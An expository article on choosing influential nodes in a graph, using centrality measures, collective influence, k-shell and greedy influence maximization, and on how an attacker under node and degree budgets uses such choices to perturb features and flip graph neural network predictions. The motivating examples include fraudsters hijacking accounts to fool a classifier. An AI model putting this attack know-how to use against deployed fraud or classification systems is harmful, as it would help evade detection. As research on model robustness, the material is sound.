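# Selecting influential nodes in a graph and using them to attack message-passing models

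## Graphs, message-passing models and what an attacker can change

Selecting influential nodes means finding the few nodes in a network from which a change spreads to the most others. Epidemiologists face this problem when they decide whom to vaccinate first, and advertisers when they decide who should get a free sample. A version of it also arises in attacks on graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN predicts something about each node, such as whether an account belongs to a fraudster, using data from that node and the nodes around it. Someone who alters one account can therefore change what the model predicts about another. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry data. An attacker who can alter only a few nodes will want to find the influential ones.

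GNNs belong to a wider class, message-passing models, in which each node repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours.

### Graphs and node classification

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge connects two nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours. For computation, the graph is represented by an adjacency matrix $A$, which has one row and one column per node. Entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, so row $i$ sums to the degree of node $i$.

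Take a graph of twelve nodes. P and Q each have edges to the same six leaves, numbered 1 to 6, and no edge to each other. R has edges to three other leaves, 7 to 9, and those four nodes form a separate piece with no path to the rest. (Graph theorists usually reserve "leaf" for a node of degree 1; here it means any of the nine numbered nodes.)

| Node | Neighbours | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 |
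| Q | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| R | 7 to 9 | 3 |
| Each of 1 to 6 | P and Q | 2 |
| Each of 7 to 9 | R | 1 |

Each node usually also has a list of $D$ numbers, called features, that describe the account, document or machine it stands for. These lists are the rows of a feature matrix $X$. In node classification, some nodes have known labels and the model predicts the labels of the others. For each node, it computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong classes. An attack succeeds on a node when it makes the margin negative.

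Most experiments on choosing nodes to attack use three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Their nodes are documents, their edges are citations with the direction ignored, and each node's features record which words the document contains (Kipf and Welling, 2016, *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*). Edge counts differ slightly between papers. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) excludes self-loops (edges from a node to itself) and lists slightly fewer edges than Kipf and Welling.

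| Dataset | Nodes | Edges, Kipf and Welling | Edges, Ma and colleagues | Classes | Features per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 5,278 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 4,552 | 6 | 3,703 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 44,324 | 3 | 500 |

These graphs are small and sparse. On the lower counts, the average document has about four neighbours in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer. They remain standard, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses all three alongside three other graphs. Papers differ in how much of each graph they train on. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled documents per class, which is 140 in Cora, while Ma and colleagues train on 60% of the nodes and Ngo and colleagues on 10%, so accuracies from different papers cannot be compared directly.

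### One layer of a graph convolutional network

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave a common form to at least eight earlier models. At each step a node adds up messages computed from its neighbours' states, and an update function combines the total with the node's own state. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a particularly simple case. Its layer $l$ computes, for every node $i$,

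$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, W^{(l)} h_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's feature list and $N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours. The layer first multiplies each node's vector by a learned matrix $W^{(l)}$ that all nodes share. It then takes a weighted sum of the results over $N(i)$. Finally, it applies the function $\sigma$, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer omits $\sigma$ and outputs the logits.

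The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend only on the graph. Kipf and Welling use $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the size of $N(i)$, one more than the degree. In matrix form the layer is $H^{(l)} = \sigma(\hat{A} H^{(l-1)} W^{(l)})$, where the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ contains the weights. A common variant sets $\alpha_{ij} = 1/d_i$, which makes the sum a plain average. Much of the theory of node selection uses this variant because averages are easier to analyse.

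In the twelve-node graph, the averaging version computes leaf 1's new state as the average of the vectors of leaf 1, P and Q. P's new state is the average of seven vectors, its own and those of six leaves. A change to P's features therefore enters leaf 1's new state with weight 1/3, while the same change to leaf 1's features enters P's with weight 1/7. The two directions of the edge have different weights because a node with fewer neighbours gives each of them more weight.

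Two other architectures recur in the experiments. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduces the graph attention network (GAT), which replaces the fixed weights with learned ones. The GAT computes each weight from the features of the two nodes and scales the weights to sum to 1 over the neighbourhood. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces the jumping knowledge network (JK-Net), which keeps each node's state from every layer and combines these states at the end, so that a node's final representation can draw on near or distant neighbours.

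### Why depth limits reach

After one layer, a change to P's features reaches P and leaves 1 to 6. After two layers, it also reaches Q, although P and Q share no edge. Each of the six leaves carries a third of P's change after the first layer, and Q takes a seventh of each leaf's value in the second. Ignoring the matrices $W$ and the ReLU, Q therefore receives 6 × 1/7 × 1/3 = 2/7 of the change. The change never reaches R or its leaves, however many layers the model has.

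The same holds in general. Every layer multiplies the node states by $\hat{A}$ once, and entry $(i,j)$ of the product $\hat{A}^L$ differs from zero only if some path of at most $L$ edges connects $i$ and $j$. (Each node belongs to its own neighbourhood, so a change can also stay in place for a step, which is why shorter paths count.) Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, write the effect out for a GCN without its ReLUs: a change $\Delta X$ to the features changes the output by

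$$\hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W$$

where $W$ is the product of all the layers' weight matrices. With the ReLUs back in place the formula is only an approximation, but the limit of $L$ steps still holds. It holds for GAT too, since attention reweights neighbours without adding any.

Two layers are the usual choice. Xu and colleagues note that GCNs perform best on citation networks at that depth and get worse when deeper, and Mafi and colleagues still call two-layer GCNs the most common variant in 2026. With two layers, an altered document in Cora can affect only its neighbours and their neighbours. The JK-Nets that Ma and colleagues attack have seven layers, so an altered node can reach far more of the graph. But it may barely affect the nodes it can reach. Model influence, which is how strongly one node's input changes another's output, depends on the paths between the two nodes and can be close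 to zero.

### Kinds of attack

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) define the terms that most later papers use. An evasion attack alters the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack alters the data from which the model learns. Zügner and colleagues point out that the two are harder to separate on graphs, because training often uses the whole graph, including the features of the nodes whose labels the model will later predict. Changing one of those nodes therefore also changes the training data.

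In an evasion attack, an altered node can affect only nodes within $L$ steps of it. In a poisoning attack, an altered node within range of a labelled one can shift the weight matrices, which all nodes share, so poisoning P could in principle change the prediction for leaf 9. Most work on node selection assumes evasion, as do the counts on the twelve-node graph.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to raise the misclassification rate, the share of nodes across the graph whose predicted label is wrong. A targeted attack is meant to change the predictions for particular nodes. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target nodes from the nodes that the attacker controls, and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account they don't control. They call this an influencer attack, in contrast to a direct attack, which changes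 the target's own features or edges. Influencer and untargeted attacks depend on how far changes spread through the graph, which hardly matters for a direct attack.

The attacker's knowledge is harder to classify. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the data and the labels. A grey-box attacker lacks the parameters but has some of the rest, typically the training labels, and can train a surrogate model. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, a black-box attacker has neither parameters nor training labels but may still query the model and see its predictions. Ma and colleagues rule out queries as well. In their strict black-box setting, the attacker sees no parameters, predictions or internal representations such as the vectors $h_i^{(l)}$, and works mainly from the graph.

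Authors do not use these names consistently. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry and note that computer-vision researchers sometimes call a similar setting "no-box". *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses "strict black-box" for an attacker who has the true labels of some test nodes and trains a surrogate on them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, also train a surrogate on the graph under attack while claiming the strict setting. This is consistent if "strict" refers only to access to the model, but an attacker with labels knows much more than one who has only a list of edges.

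Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker changes. The attacker may alter the features of existing nodes, alter the edges between them, or add fake nodes and connect them to real ones. Changes to features and edges are usually limited by a budget on the total number of altered entries in $X$ and $A$. Zügner and colleagues also require the new graph's degree distribution to resemble the old one, since a small budget alone does not guarantee that a change goes unnoticed. Added nodes need their own limits, and *Navigating the Black Box* caps both their number and their degree. *JANUS* (2025) treats node injection as a separate category because the attacker leaves existing nodes and edges alone and has full control of the new nodes. The attacker then chooses where to attach new nodes instead of which existing nodes to alter.

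### A few ordinary accounts

A budget on the total number of changes still lets the attacker make them anywhere. Ma and colleagues object that real attackers have no such freedom. On a social network they might run a few bot accounts, which are unlikely to be among the best-connected, and they would struggle to take over a celebrity's. The 2020 paper therefore restricts the attack set $S$, the nodes whose inputs the attacker alters, in two ways:

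$$|S| \le r \quad \text{and} \quad d_i \le m \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

The number $r$ is the node budget. The number $m$ is the degree cap, with high degree standing in for celebrity. In the experiments $r$ is 1% of the nodes, which comes to 27 documents in Cora and 197 in Pubmed. The cap equals the lowest degree found among the top 10% of nodes, or among the top 30% in a harsher version. (The larger percentage gives the lower cap, which is easy to misread in the results.)

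The attacker first selects $S$, then adds the same small vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every node in it. Because $\epsilon$ is the same for all nodes, any difference in damage between two attack sets comes from the choice of nodes. It also makes the attack somewhat less realistic, because features in Cora and Citeseer are 0 or 1, for a word absent or present, and adding $\epsilon$ does not keep them binary. Yang and colleagues keep both limits on $S$ but jointly choose the nodes and a separate feature change for each, arguing that optimising the two steps separately can miss the best combination.

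Under such limits, the attack's success depends heavily on which nodes are chosen. Trying every option is infeasible, since Cora alone has about 4 × 10<sup>64</sup> different sets of 27 documents. In the strict black-box setting, the attacker cannot test even one of these sets against the model and has to score nodes from the graph instead.

In the twelve-node graph, an attacker with a node budget of two and no degree cap can choose from 66 pairs, few enough to check by hand. (A cap of five neighbours would rule out P and Q.) The attacker's goal is to alter the pair that affects the most other nodes. P and Q have the highest degrees, but every neighbour of Q is also a neighbour of P.

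## Centrality measures and the kinds of spread they assume

A centrality measure scores a node using only its position in the graph. Degree is the simplest of hundreds of such measures. Most of them put P and Q at the top of the twelve-node graph, but their scores for R vary widely. PageRank gives R the same score as P, while eigenvector centrality gives it zero. The scores differ because each measure assumes a particular kind of movement through the network, such as a parcel taking the shortest route or a rumour that everyone repeats. An attacker therefore needs a measure whose assumption fits the model under attack.

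### Neighbours, distances and shortest paths

Write $k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$ for the degree of node $i$. Degree ignores everything more than one step away.

Closeness centrality takes in the rest of the network. If $d(i,j)$ is the number of edges on a shortest path between $i$ and $j$, and the graph has $n$ nodes, then

$$C(i) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{j \ne i} d(i,j)}$$

which is the inverse of the average distance. The formula fails on a graph in several pieces, where some distances are infinite and every node scores zero. Two common repairs give opposite verdicts on R. Newman (2005), in *A measure of betweenness centrality*, averages only over the nodes that $i$ can reach. R then becomes the most central node of all, at an average distance of 1 from its three leaves, against 8/7 for P, which is two steps from Q. Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality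 measures by empirical flow data*, instead add up inverse distances and count an unreachable node as zero. Up to a constant factor, P then scores 6.5 and R only 3, less than the 4.5 of leaf 1. The second repair suits an attacker better, because it rewards a node for reaching many others.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the way between two others:

$$B(i) = \sum_{s<t;\; s,t \neq i} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

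Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. Each pair of leaves 1 to 6 has two shortest paths, one through P and one through Q. Each of these 15 pairs therefore adds 0.5 to P's score, for a total of 7.5. Each of the three pairs among R's own leaves adds 1 to R's score.

### Walks of every length

A walk, unlike a path, may visit the same node twice. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^\ell$ counts the walks of length $\ell$ from $i$ to $j$. Several centralities are weighted sums of these counts.

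Eigenvector centrality makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. In effect it compares the numbers of very long walks that start at each node. These numbers grow by a factor of about $\lambda$ per step, and the two pieces of the twelve-node graph have different factors, $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ for P's piece and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for R's. Long walks in P's piece come to outnumber those in R's without limit, so R and its leaves all score zero, while leaf 1 gets 58% of P's score. A weaker form of the problem affects connected networks too. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, note that a few hubs (nodes of very high degree) can carry most of the total and leave everyone else with scores too small to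 rank.

Katz centrality avoids this by discounting long walks. It solves

$$x_i = 1 + \alpha \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1/\lambda$$

which amounts to counting every walk from $i$ and multiplying a walk of length $\ell$ by $\alpha^\ell$. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the ranking matches degree, and as $\alpha$ approaches $1/\lambda$ it approaches eigenvector centrality. The choice can reverse an order. At $\alpha = 0.05$ R beats leaf 1 by 1.16 to 1.13, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ leaf 1 wins by 2.69 to 1.82.

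PageRank, which Google introduced to rank web pages, follows a random walker. With probability $c$, usually 0.85, the walker moves to a random neighbour, and otherwise it jumps to a random node anywhere in the graph. A node's score is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run:

$$x_i = \frac{1-c}{n} + c \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\, x_j}{k_j}$$

PageRank differs from Katz mainly in dividing by $k_j$, so node $j$ splits its discounted score among its neighbours instead of passing a full copy to each. This gives R the same score as P for any value of $c$, because P has twice as many leaves as R but shares all of them with Q, whereas R's leaves have no other neighbour.

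The table gives the scores for four nodes (Q's scores always match P's). Two of the measures, k-shell and collective influence, are defined alongside the experiments that made them known.

| Measure | What it assumes or counts | P | Leaf 1 | R | Leaf 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | One step to every neighbour | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Closeness, inverse distances | Shortest paths from the node | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
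| Betweenness | Shortest paths through the node | 7.5 | 0.17 | 3 | 0 |
| Eigenvector, P set to 1 | Very long walks | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Katz, $\alpha = 0.2$ | All walks, long ones discounted | 4.23 | 2.69 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| PageRank, $c = 0.85$ | A random walk with jumps | 0.160 | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.058 |
| k-shell | Depth in the densely connected core | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Collective influence, radius 1 | Onward edges at the edge of a ball | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

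### Matching the measure to the flow

The sociologist Stephen Borgatti argued in *Centrality and network flow* (2005) that such disagreements are to be expected. He classifies flows by the route they take and by how they pass from node to node. The route may be a shortest path, any path, a trail (which may revisit nodes but not edges) or a walk. At each step, the thing that flows may move to the next node (like a parcel), be copied to one neighbour at a time (like gossip) or be copied to all neighbours at once (like a broadcast). Each centrality measure predicts how often or how soon traffic reaches a node under one combination of route and transfer method. When Borgatti simulated other flows, the standard formulas gave what he calls the "wrong" answer.

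Betweenness suits things that move like parcels, by the shortest routes, with equal traffic between every pair of nodes. Closeness suits parcels and also broadcasts, because something that spreads along all routes at once also travels along the shortest. PageRank is based on a walker that visits one neighbour at a time. Ghosh and Lerman (2012), in *Rethinking centrality*, argue that this misrepresents epidemics and online posts, which can reach many neighbours at once. On two datasets with that kind of spread, they found that Alpha-Centrality, a close relative of Katz, ranked nodes better than PageRank did.

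The practical effect of a mismatch is less clear. Bockholt and Zweig took four datasets of real movements and recomputed closeness and betweenness using the observed routes and traffic instead of the assumed ones. One dataset came from a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible, which should suit betweenness well. Of five players who went from "Train" to "Apple", none found a three-click route, and all five passed through "Food", which lies on no shortest path. Yet the overall rankings changed little across almost all the datasets. Some individual nodes moved a long way, including some near the top, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants only the top few.

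In Borgatti's terms, a message-passing layer broadcasts along walks. Each node sends its state to all its neighbours at once, and part of a change can return along the edge it arrived on. Betweenness is therefore a poor match for a GNN, because it assumes that a single parcel travels along a shortest path. Walk-based measures are closer, although some copy a node's score to each neighbour and others divide it among them.

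### Good sources and good nodes to remove

Influence can also mean two different things. Borgatti's *The Key Player Problem* distinguishes finding nodes that can reach as many others as possible from finding nodes whose removal would most disrupt communication. A health agency faces the first problem when it chooses people to train to pass on advice, and the second when it decides whom to quarantine.

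P is a better source than R, since it can reach seven other nodes and R can reach only three. But removing P disconnects none of the remaining nodes, because Q still joins all six leaves. Removing R isolates its three leaves and raises the number of separate pieces from two to four. On Borgatti's finer measure, the share of surviving pairs with no path between them, the two removals are almost equal, with 28 of 55 pairs for P and 27 of 55 for R, because removing P also shrinks the larger piece. P still scores higher than R on betweenness, which counts the paths through a node even if other paths could replace them. Borgatti gives a similar example, in which removing the node that scores highest on every centrality considered does not split the network, while removing a different node breaks it into five pieces.

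The two problems can have quite different solutions in the same real network. Borgatti analysed the acquaintance network of 293 people who injected drugs in Hartford, Connecticut. Removing the two people who connected the halves of the main group split it, but a health programme needed 14 of its members to reach just over half of the group.

An attacker who alters a node's features leaves the node and its edges in place, so the attacker needs to choose nodes from which the change will reach many others. However, much of the evidence on "influential" nodes comes from experiments that remove nodes from the graph.

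*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. One had edges between random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had about the same degree. In the other, new nodes preferred to attach to well-connected ones, which produces a scale-free network, with a few hubs and many nodes of low degree. The paper tests what happens when nodes are removed either at random or in descending order of degree. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of nodes left the average shortest path length unchanged, while removing the 5% with the highest degrees doubled it. When nodes were removed by degree, the scale-free network fell apart after losing about 18% of them, compared with 28% for the random network. Real networks were more fragile to removal by degree. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke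 up after losing 3% of them, and a sample of the web with 325,729 pages broke up after losing 6.7%.

These results establish that hubs matter more than random nodes in networks with very unequal degrees. They leave open whether degree is the best way to choose. Morone and Makse argue that it is not, partly because hubs often link to one another, so that removing several of them damages the same region repeatedly. They look for the smallest set whose removal destroys the giant component, the connected piece that contains a large share of all nodes, and score each node by its collective influence:

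$$\mathrm{CI}_\ell(i) = (k_i - 1) \sum_{j \in \partial \mathrm{Ball}(i,\ell)} (k_j - 1)$$

The sum runs over the nodes exactly $\ell$ steps from $i$. Subtracting 1 from each degree leaves out the edge by which a path arrives, so only onward edges count. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the degrees around it and repeats. A node with few neighbours can score highly if it has hubs around it, which would be useful to an attacker who is barred from choosing high-degree nodes. In the twelve-node graph, R scores zero because its leaves have no onward edges. Collective influence therefore misses the only node whose removal isolates others, because the method is designed to destroy loops and R's part of the graph has none.

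Morone and Makse estimated that destroying the giant component of a random network with 200,000 nodes and an average degree of 3.5 requires removing at least about 19.3% of the nodes. Collective influence came close to that minimum. When the same share was removed by degree or PageRank, 50–60% of the network stayed connected. In a network of 14 million mobile phone users in Mexico, collective influence needed half a million fewer immunisations than degree, even when the degree method also updated its scores after each removal.

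The test somewhat favours the new method because success is measured by the size of the giant component, the quantity the algorithm is built to reduce. The theory holds strictly only for networks that look like trees at short range, though Morone and Makse expect it to apply to real networks if loops are not too dense. They treat spreading and removal as a single problem, but their argument for spreading relies on a model in which a node changes state once a fixed number of its neighbours have done so, and it may not apply to other kinds of spread. *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation* (2016) presents a refined algorithm that reaches the exact optimum on random graphs whose nodes all have three neighbours. The paper describes the original version as nearly optimal and recommends it for very large networks because it is faster.

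### Shells and epidemics

*Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues, 2010) tested sources of spread directly. Its measure, the k-shell index, comes from peeling the network. Peeling first removes every node with one neighbour and continues until no such node remains, since each removal may create new ones. The removed nodes form shell 1. Repeating the process with nodes that have at most two remaining neighbours gives shell 2, and so on. A hub whose neighbours are all loosely connected ends up in an outer shell despite its high degree. This is why R is in shell 1, while P, Q and leaves 1 to 6 are in shell 2.

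The team simulated epidemics on four social networks: hospital inpatients in Sweden, email accounts at a London university department, film actors and 3.4 million LiveJournal users. Each infectious node has one chance to infect each susceptible neighbour, with probability $\beta$, and then becomes immune. A node's influence is the average size of the epidemics that start there.

Two inpatients each had 96 contacts, but infections that started with the one in shell 63 regularly spread across much of the network, while those that started with the one in shell 26 mostly stayed local. A third inpatient, also in shell 63 but with far fewer contacts, spread infection about as widely as the first. Kitsak and colleagues compared whole rankings by measuring how far the epidemics from the top-ranked nodes fell short of those from the best spreaders. Among the inpatients, the shortfall for k-shell was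 generally about half that for degree, and the shortfall for betweenness exceeded 40%. The k-shell order also survived the random deletion of half the edges, which would help an attacker who sees only part of a graph.

The advantage of k-shell over degree depends on the network and on $\beta$. Rewiring the edges at random while keeping every node's degree moved all the hubs into the core, and degree then worked just as well as k-shell. When $\beta$ was large, epidemics reached most of the network from almost any starting node. K-shell did worse than degree at choosing several sources together, because nodes in the innermost shell are often each other's neighbours.

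K-shell decomposition can also rank poor spreaders highly when they belong to tightly knit groups. *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (2014) makes this objection in its title. Kitsak and colleagues had already found that some LiveJournal accounts with high shell indices spread little because they belonged to fictional characters in online games who linked mainly to one another. Fake accounts that befriend each other could reach a high shell in the same way.

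### Ranking ordinary nodes

Most studies judge a centrality by its top few nodes, which doesn't show whether it orders the rest well. A measure that works well in the dense region around a network's hubs may work badly in the sparser remainder. Ranks also don't show how much nodes differ in importance. The tenth node may matter almost as much as the first or hardly at all. Coarse measures barely distinguish ordinary nodes. For example, the 3.4 million LiveJournal users fall into at most 100 shells, and the 12,701 email accounts into 23. These weaknesses matter little to a marketer who wants the best-connected customers, but an attacker under a degree cap has to choose among the nodes that centralities rank least accurately.

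Node influence metrics attempt to measure the spreading power of every node, including the weak ones. One of the most general is the expected force, which Glenn Lawyer introduced in 2015. It considers only the start of an epidemic. List every possible sequence of two transmissions that begins at node $i$. Each sequence $s$ produces a cluster of three infected nodes, and $D_s$ is the number of edges that lead out of that cluster. Then

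$$\mathrm{ExF}(i) = -\sum_{s} p_s \ln p_s, \qquad p_s = \frac{D_s}{\sum_{s'} D_{s'}}$$

The expected force is an entropy, and it is high when an infection has many ways to get started. Six sequences are possible from R, each with one edge leading out, so its expected force is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. Leaf 1 has 12 sequences and scores 2.46, and P has 36 and scores 3.56. Leaf 1 scores higher than R despite its lower degree because every infection that starts there passes through P or Q.

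Expected force correlates strongly with the outcomes of several kinds of simulated epidemic, on both artificial and real networks. Accessibility, an alternative, measures how evenly random walks that never revisit a node spread out from their starting point. It predicts epidemics well on sparse networks with long distances. Borgatti's warning still applies to metrics that assume a particular process, such as dynamic influence and impact, whose inventors acknowledge that results for one process do not carry over to others.

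### Learned rankings

Another approach is to train a model to rank the nodes. Liao, Qiu and Chen (2025), in *A Graph-Neural-Network-Entropy model of vital node identification on network attack and propagation*, do this with GNNs. A GCN that learns to predict degrees supplies each node's features. A GAT then learns to predict how far simulated epidemics spread from each node, averaged over 1,000 runs, and its output for node $i$ is an influence factor $y_i$. The final score is again an entropy:

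$$E_i = -\sum_{j \sim i} \frac{y_i}{Y_j} \log_2 \frac{y_i}{Y_j}$$

The sum runs over the neighbours $j$ of $i$, and $Y_j$ adds up the factors of all of $j$'s neighbours. Liao and colleagues trained the model on one artificial scale-free network of 1,000 nodes. They compared it with eight centralities and four other learned methods on six real networks, including a version of Cora with 2,485 documents. The table gives the percentage of nodes that six of the methods had to remove before the largest connected piece shrank to about 1% of the network.

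| Method | US airports | Email | Political blogs | Cora | Geometry co-authors | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues' model | 48 | 45 | 40 | 24 | 14 | 17 |
| Degree | 62 | 48 | 45 | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| Betweenness | 54 | 55 | 44 | 39 | 20 | 35 |
| Collective influence | 81 | 52 | 47 | 60 | 51 | 32 |
| k-shell | 82 | 58 | 58 | 56 | 36 | 66 |
| GAT alone | 94 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 81 | 98 |

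The learned ranking does best on five networks and nearly ties with degree on Cora, where degree is ahead by a fraction of a percentage point. Its lead over degree is small on most of the others. It is uncertain how much of the success comes from learning. A GAT trained on the same epidemics, but with different input features and without the entropy step, ranked nodes very badly for removal. The entropy step tends to favour well-connected nodes because its sum has one term per neighbour. If every $y_i$ were equal, the score would reduce to the sum of $\log_2(k_j)/k_j$ over the neighbours, which needs no training.

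Plain degree also beats collective influence on all six networks, contrary to what Morone and Makse found. This is most likely because Liao and colleagues appear to score every node once, on the intact network, whereas the original algorithm updates its scores after each removal. If so, the comparison tests the scoring formula but not the full method. These figures are also of little use to an attacker deciding which nodes to pick first, because breaking up Cora requires removing about a quarter of its documents, far more than the 1% budget that Ma and colleagues allow.

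Liao and colleagues also ran a spreading test, which is closer to the attacker's problem. They infected the top 5% of nodes on each list and counted how many others caught the infection. The nodes their model ranked highest infected the most others on five of the networks, and those ranked by degree did slightly better on the power grid. But the top 5% all start infected together, so the result depends partly on how much their neighbourhoods overlap, which a score for single nodes does not measure.

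## Choosing a set of nodes that spreads furthest

Two good spreaders with the same neighbours reach few more nodes together than either does alone. In the twelve-node graph, P and Q both rank at the top on most centrality measures, but something that starts at P already has a good chance of reaching everything that Q could reach. Anyone choosing several nodes therefore has to judge them as a set. Given a graph, a model of how something spreads and a number $k$, the influence maximization problem is to find the $k$ nodes from which it reaches the most nodes on average. Domingos and Richardson posed it in 2001 as a marketing problem. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015), the full version of conference papers from 2003 and 2005, presents the first efficient algorithms that provably come close to the best set.

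### Two models of spread

Both of their main models begin with a seed set $S$ of active nodes, and active nodes stay active. In the independent cascade model, a newly active node $v$ gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour $w$, and succeeds with probability $p_{vw}$ regardless of what has happened elsewhere. The process ends when a round activates no new nodes. The epidemics that Kitsak and colleagues simulated follow this model, with the same probability on every edge.

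In the linear threshold model, influence accumulates. Each neighbour $w$ of $v$ has a weight $b_{vw}$, and the weights on $v$ add up to at most 1. Before the process begins, every node draws a threshold $\theta_v$ at random between 0 and 1. Node $v$ becomes active once

$$\sum_{w\ \text{active}} b_{vw} \ge \theta_v$$

The thresholds are random because a marketer doesn't know how easily each person can be persuaded.

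The spreading influence of a seed set, $\sigma(S)$, is the expected number of active nodes at the end, including the seeds. Suppose that every edge of the twelve-node graph transmits with probability 0.5 in the independent cascade model. With P and Q as seeds, each of leaves 1 to 6 has two chances to become active and stays inactive with probability 1/4, so $\sigma = 2 + 6 \times 3/4 = 6.5$. But P alone reaches 5.97 nodes. It activates three leaves directly on average, and 82% of the time at least one leaf activates Q, which can then activate more leaves. R alone reaches only 2.5 nodes, but P can't reach any of them, so P and R together reach 8.47.

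Scoring nodes individually would not identify this pair. Each of leaves 1 to 6 reaches 5.0 nodes alone, twice as many as R. R ranks ninth of the twelve nodes as a single seed, but it is the best partner for P.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Kempe and colleagues prove that finding the best seed set is NP-hard in both models. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore study a greedy algorithm, which starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the node that increases $\sigma$ the most. In the example, it first adds node P or Q, which tie, and then R.

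The greedy algorithm works well because $\sigma$ is submodular, meaning that a node adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one:

$$\sigma(S \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(S) \;\ge\; \sigma(T \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(T) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

Q, for instance, adds 5.97 nodes to an empty set but only 0.53 to a set that already contains P.

To prove this for independent cascades, Kempe and colleagues flip the coin for every edge in advance, which doesn't affect the outcome because the timing of a flip doesn't change its odds. An edge is live if its flip succeeds and blocked otherwise. A node ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from some seed. For any fixed set of flips, adding $v$ to a seed set gains the nodes that $v$ can reach along live edges but no existing seed can. Having more seeds already can't increase this gain, so the number of active nodes is a submodular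 function of the seed set. $\sigma$ is a weighted average of these functions over all possible flips, and an average of submodular functions is submodular.

The linear threshold model needs a different way of choosing live edges. Each node $v$ keeps at most one incoming edge, the one from $w$ with probability $b_{vw}$. Because the threshold of $v$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that its active neighbours' total weight reaches the threshold equals that weight. This is also the chance that the kept edge comes from an active neighbour. Kempe and colleagues extend this reasoning step by step to the whole process, and the rest of the proof is the same.

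The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $k$ nodes and $S_i$ the greedy algorithm's set after $i$ steps. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_i$ would bring the spread to at least $\sigma(S^*)$. By submodularity, the $k$ nodes of $S^*$ together add no more than the sum of what each would add to $S_i$ separately, and the greedy algorithm's next node adds at least as much as any one of them. Hence

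$$\sigma(S^*) - \sigma(S_i) \;\le\; k\,\big[\sigma(S_{i+1}) - \sigma(S_i)\big]$$

Each step thus closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps

$$\sigma(S_k) \;\ge\; \Big[1 - \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\Big)^k\Big]\,\sigma(S^*)$$

*Limitations of Greed* (2020) notes that this factor always exceeds $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, and approaches it as $k$ grows. It is 75% for two seeds and 64% for 27, the number of documents that Ma and colleagues let an attacker alter in Cora. Under a degree cap, the greedy algorithm considers only the permitted nodes, and the guarantee still holds relative to the best permitted set.

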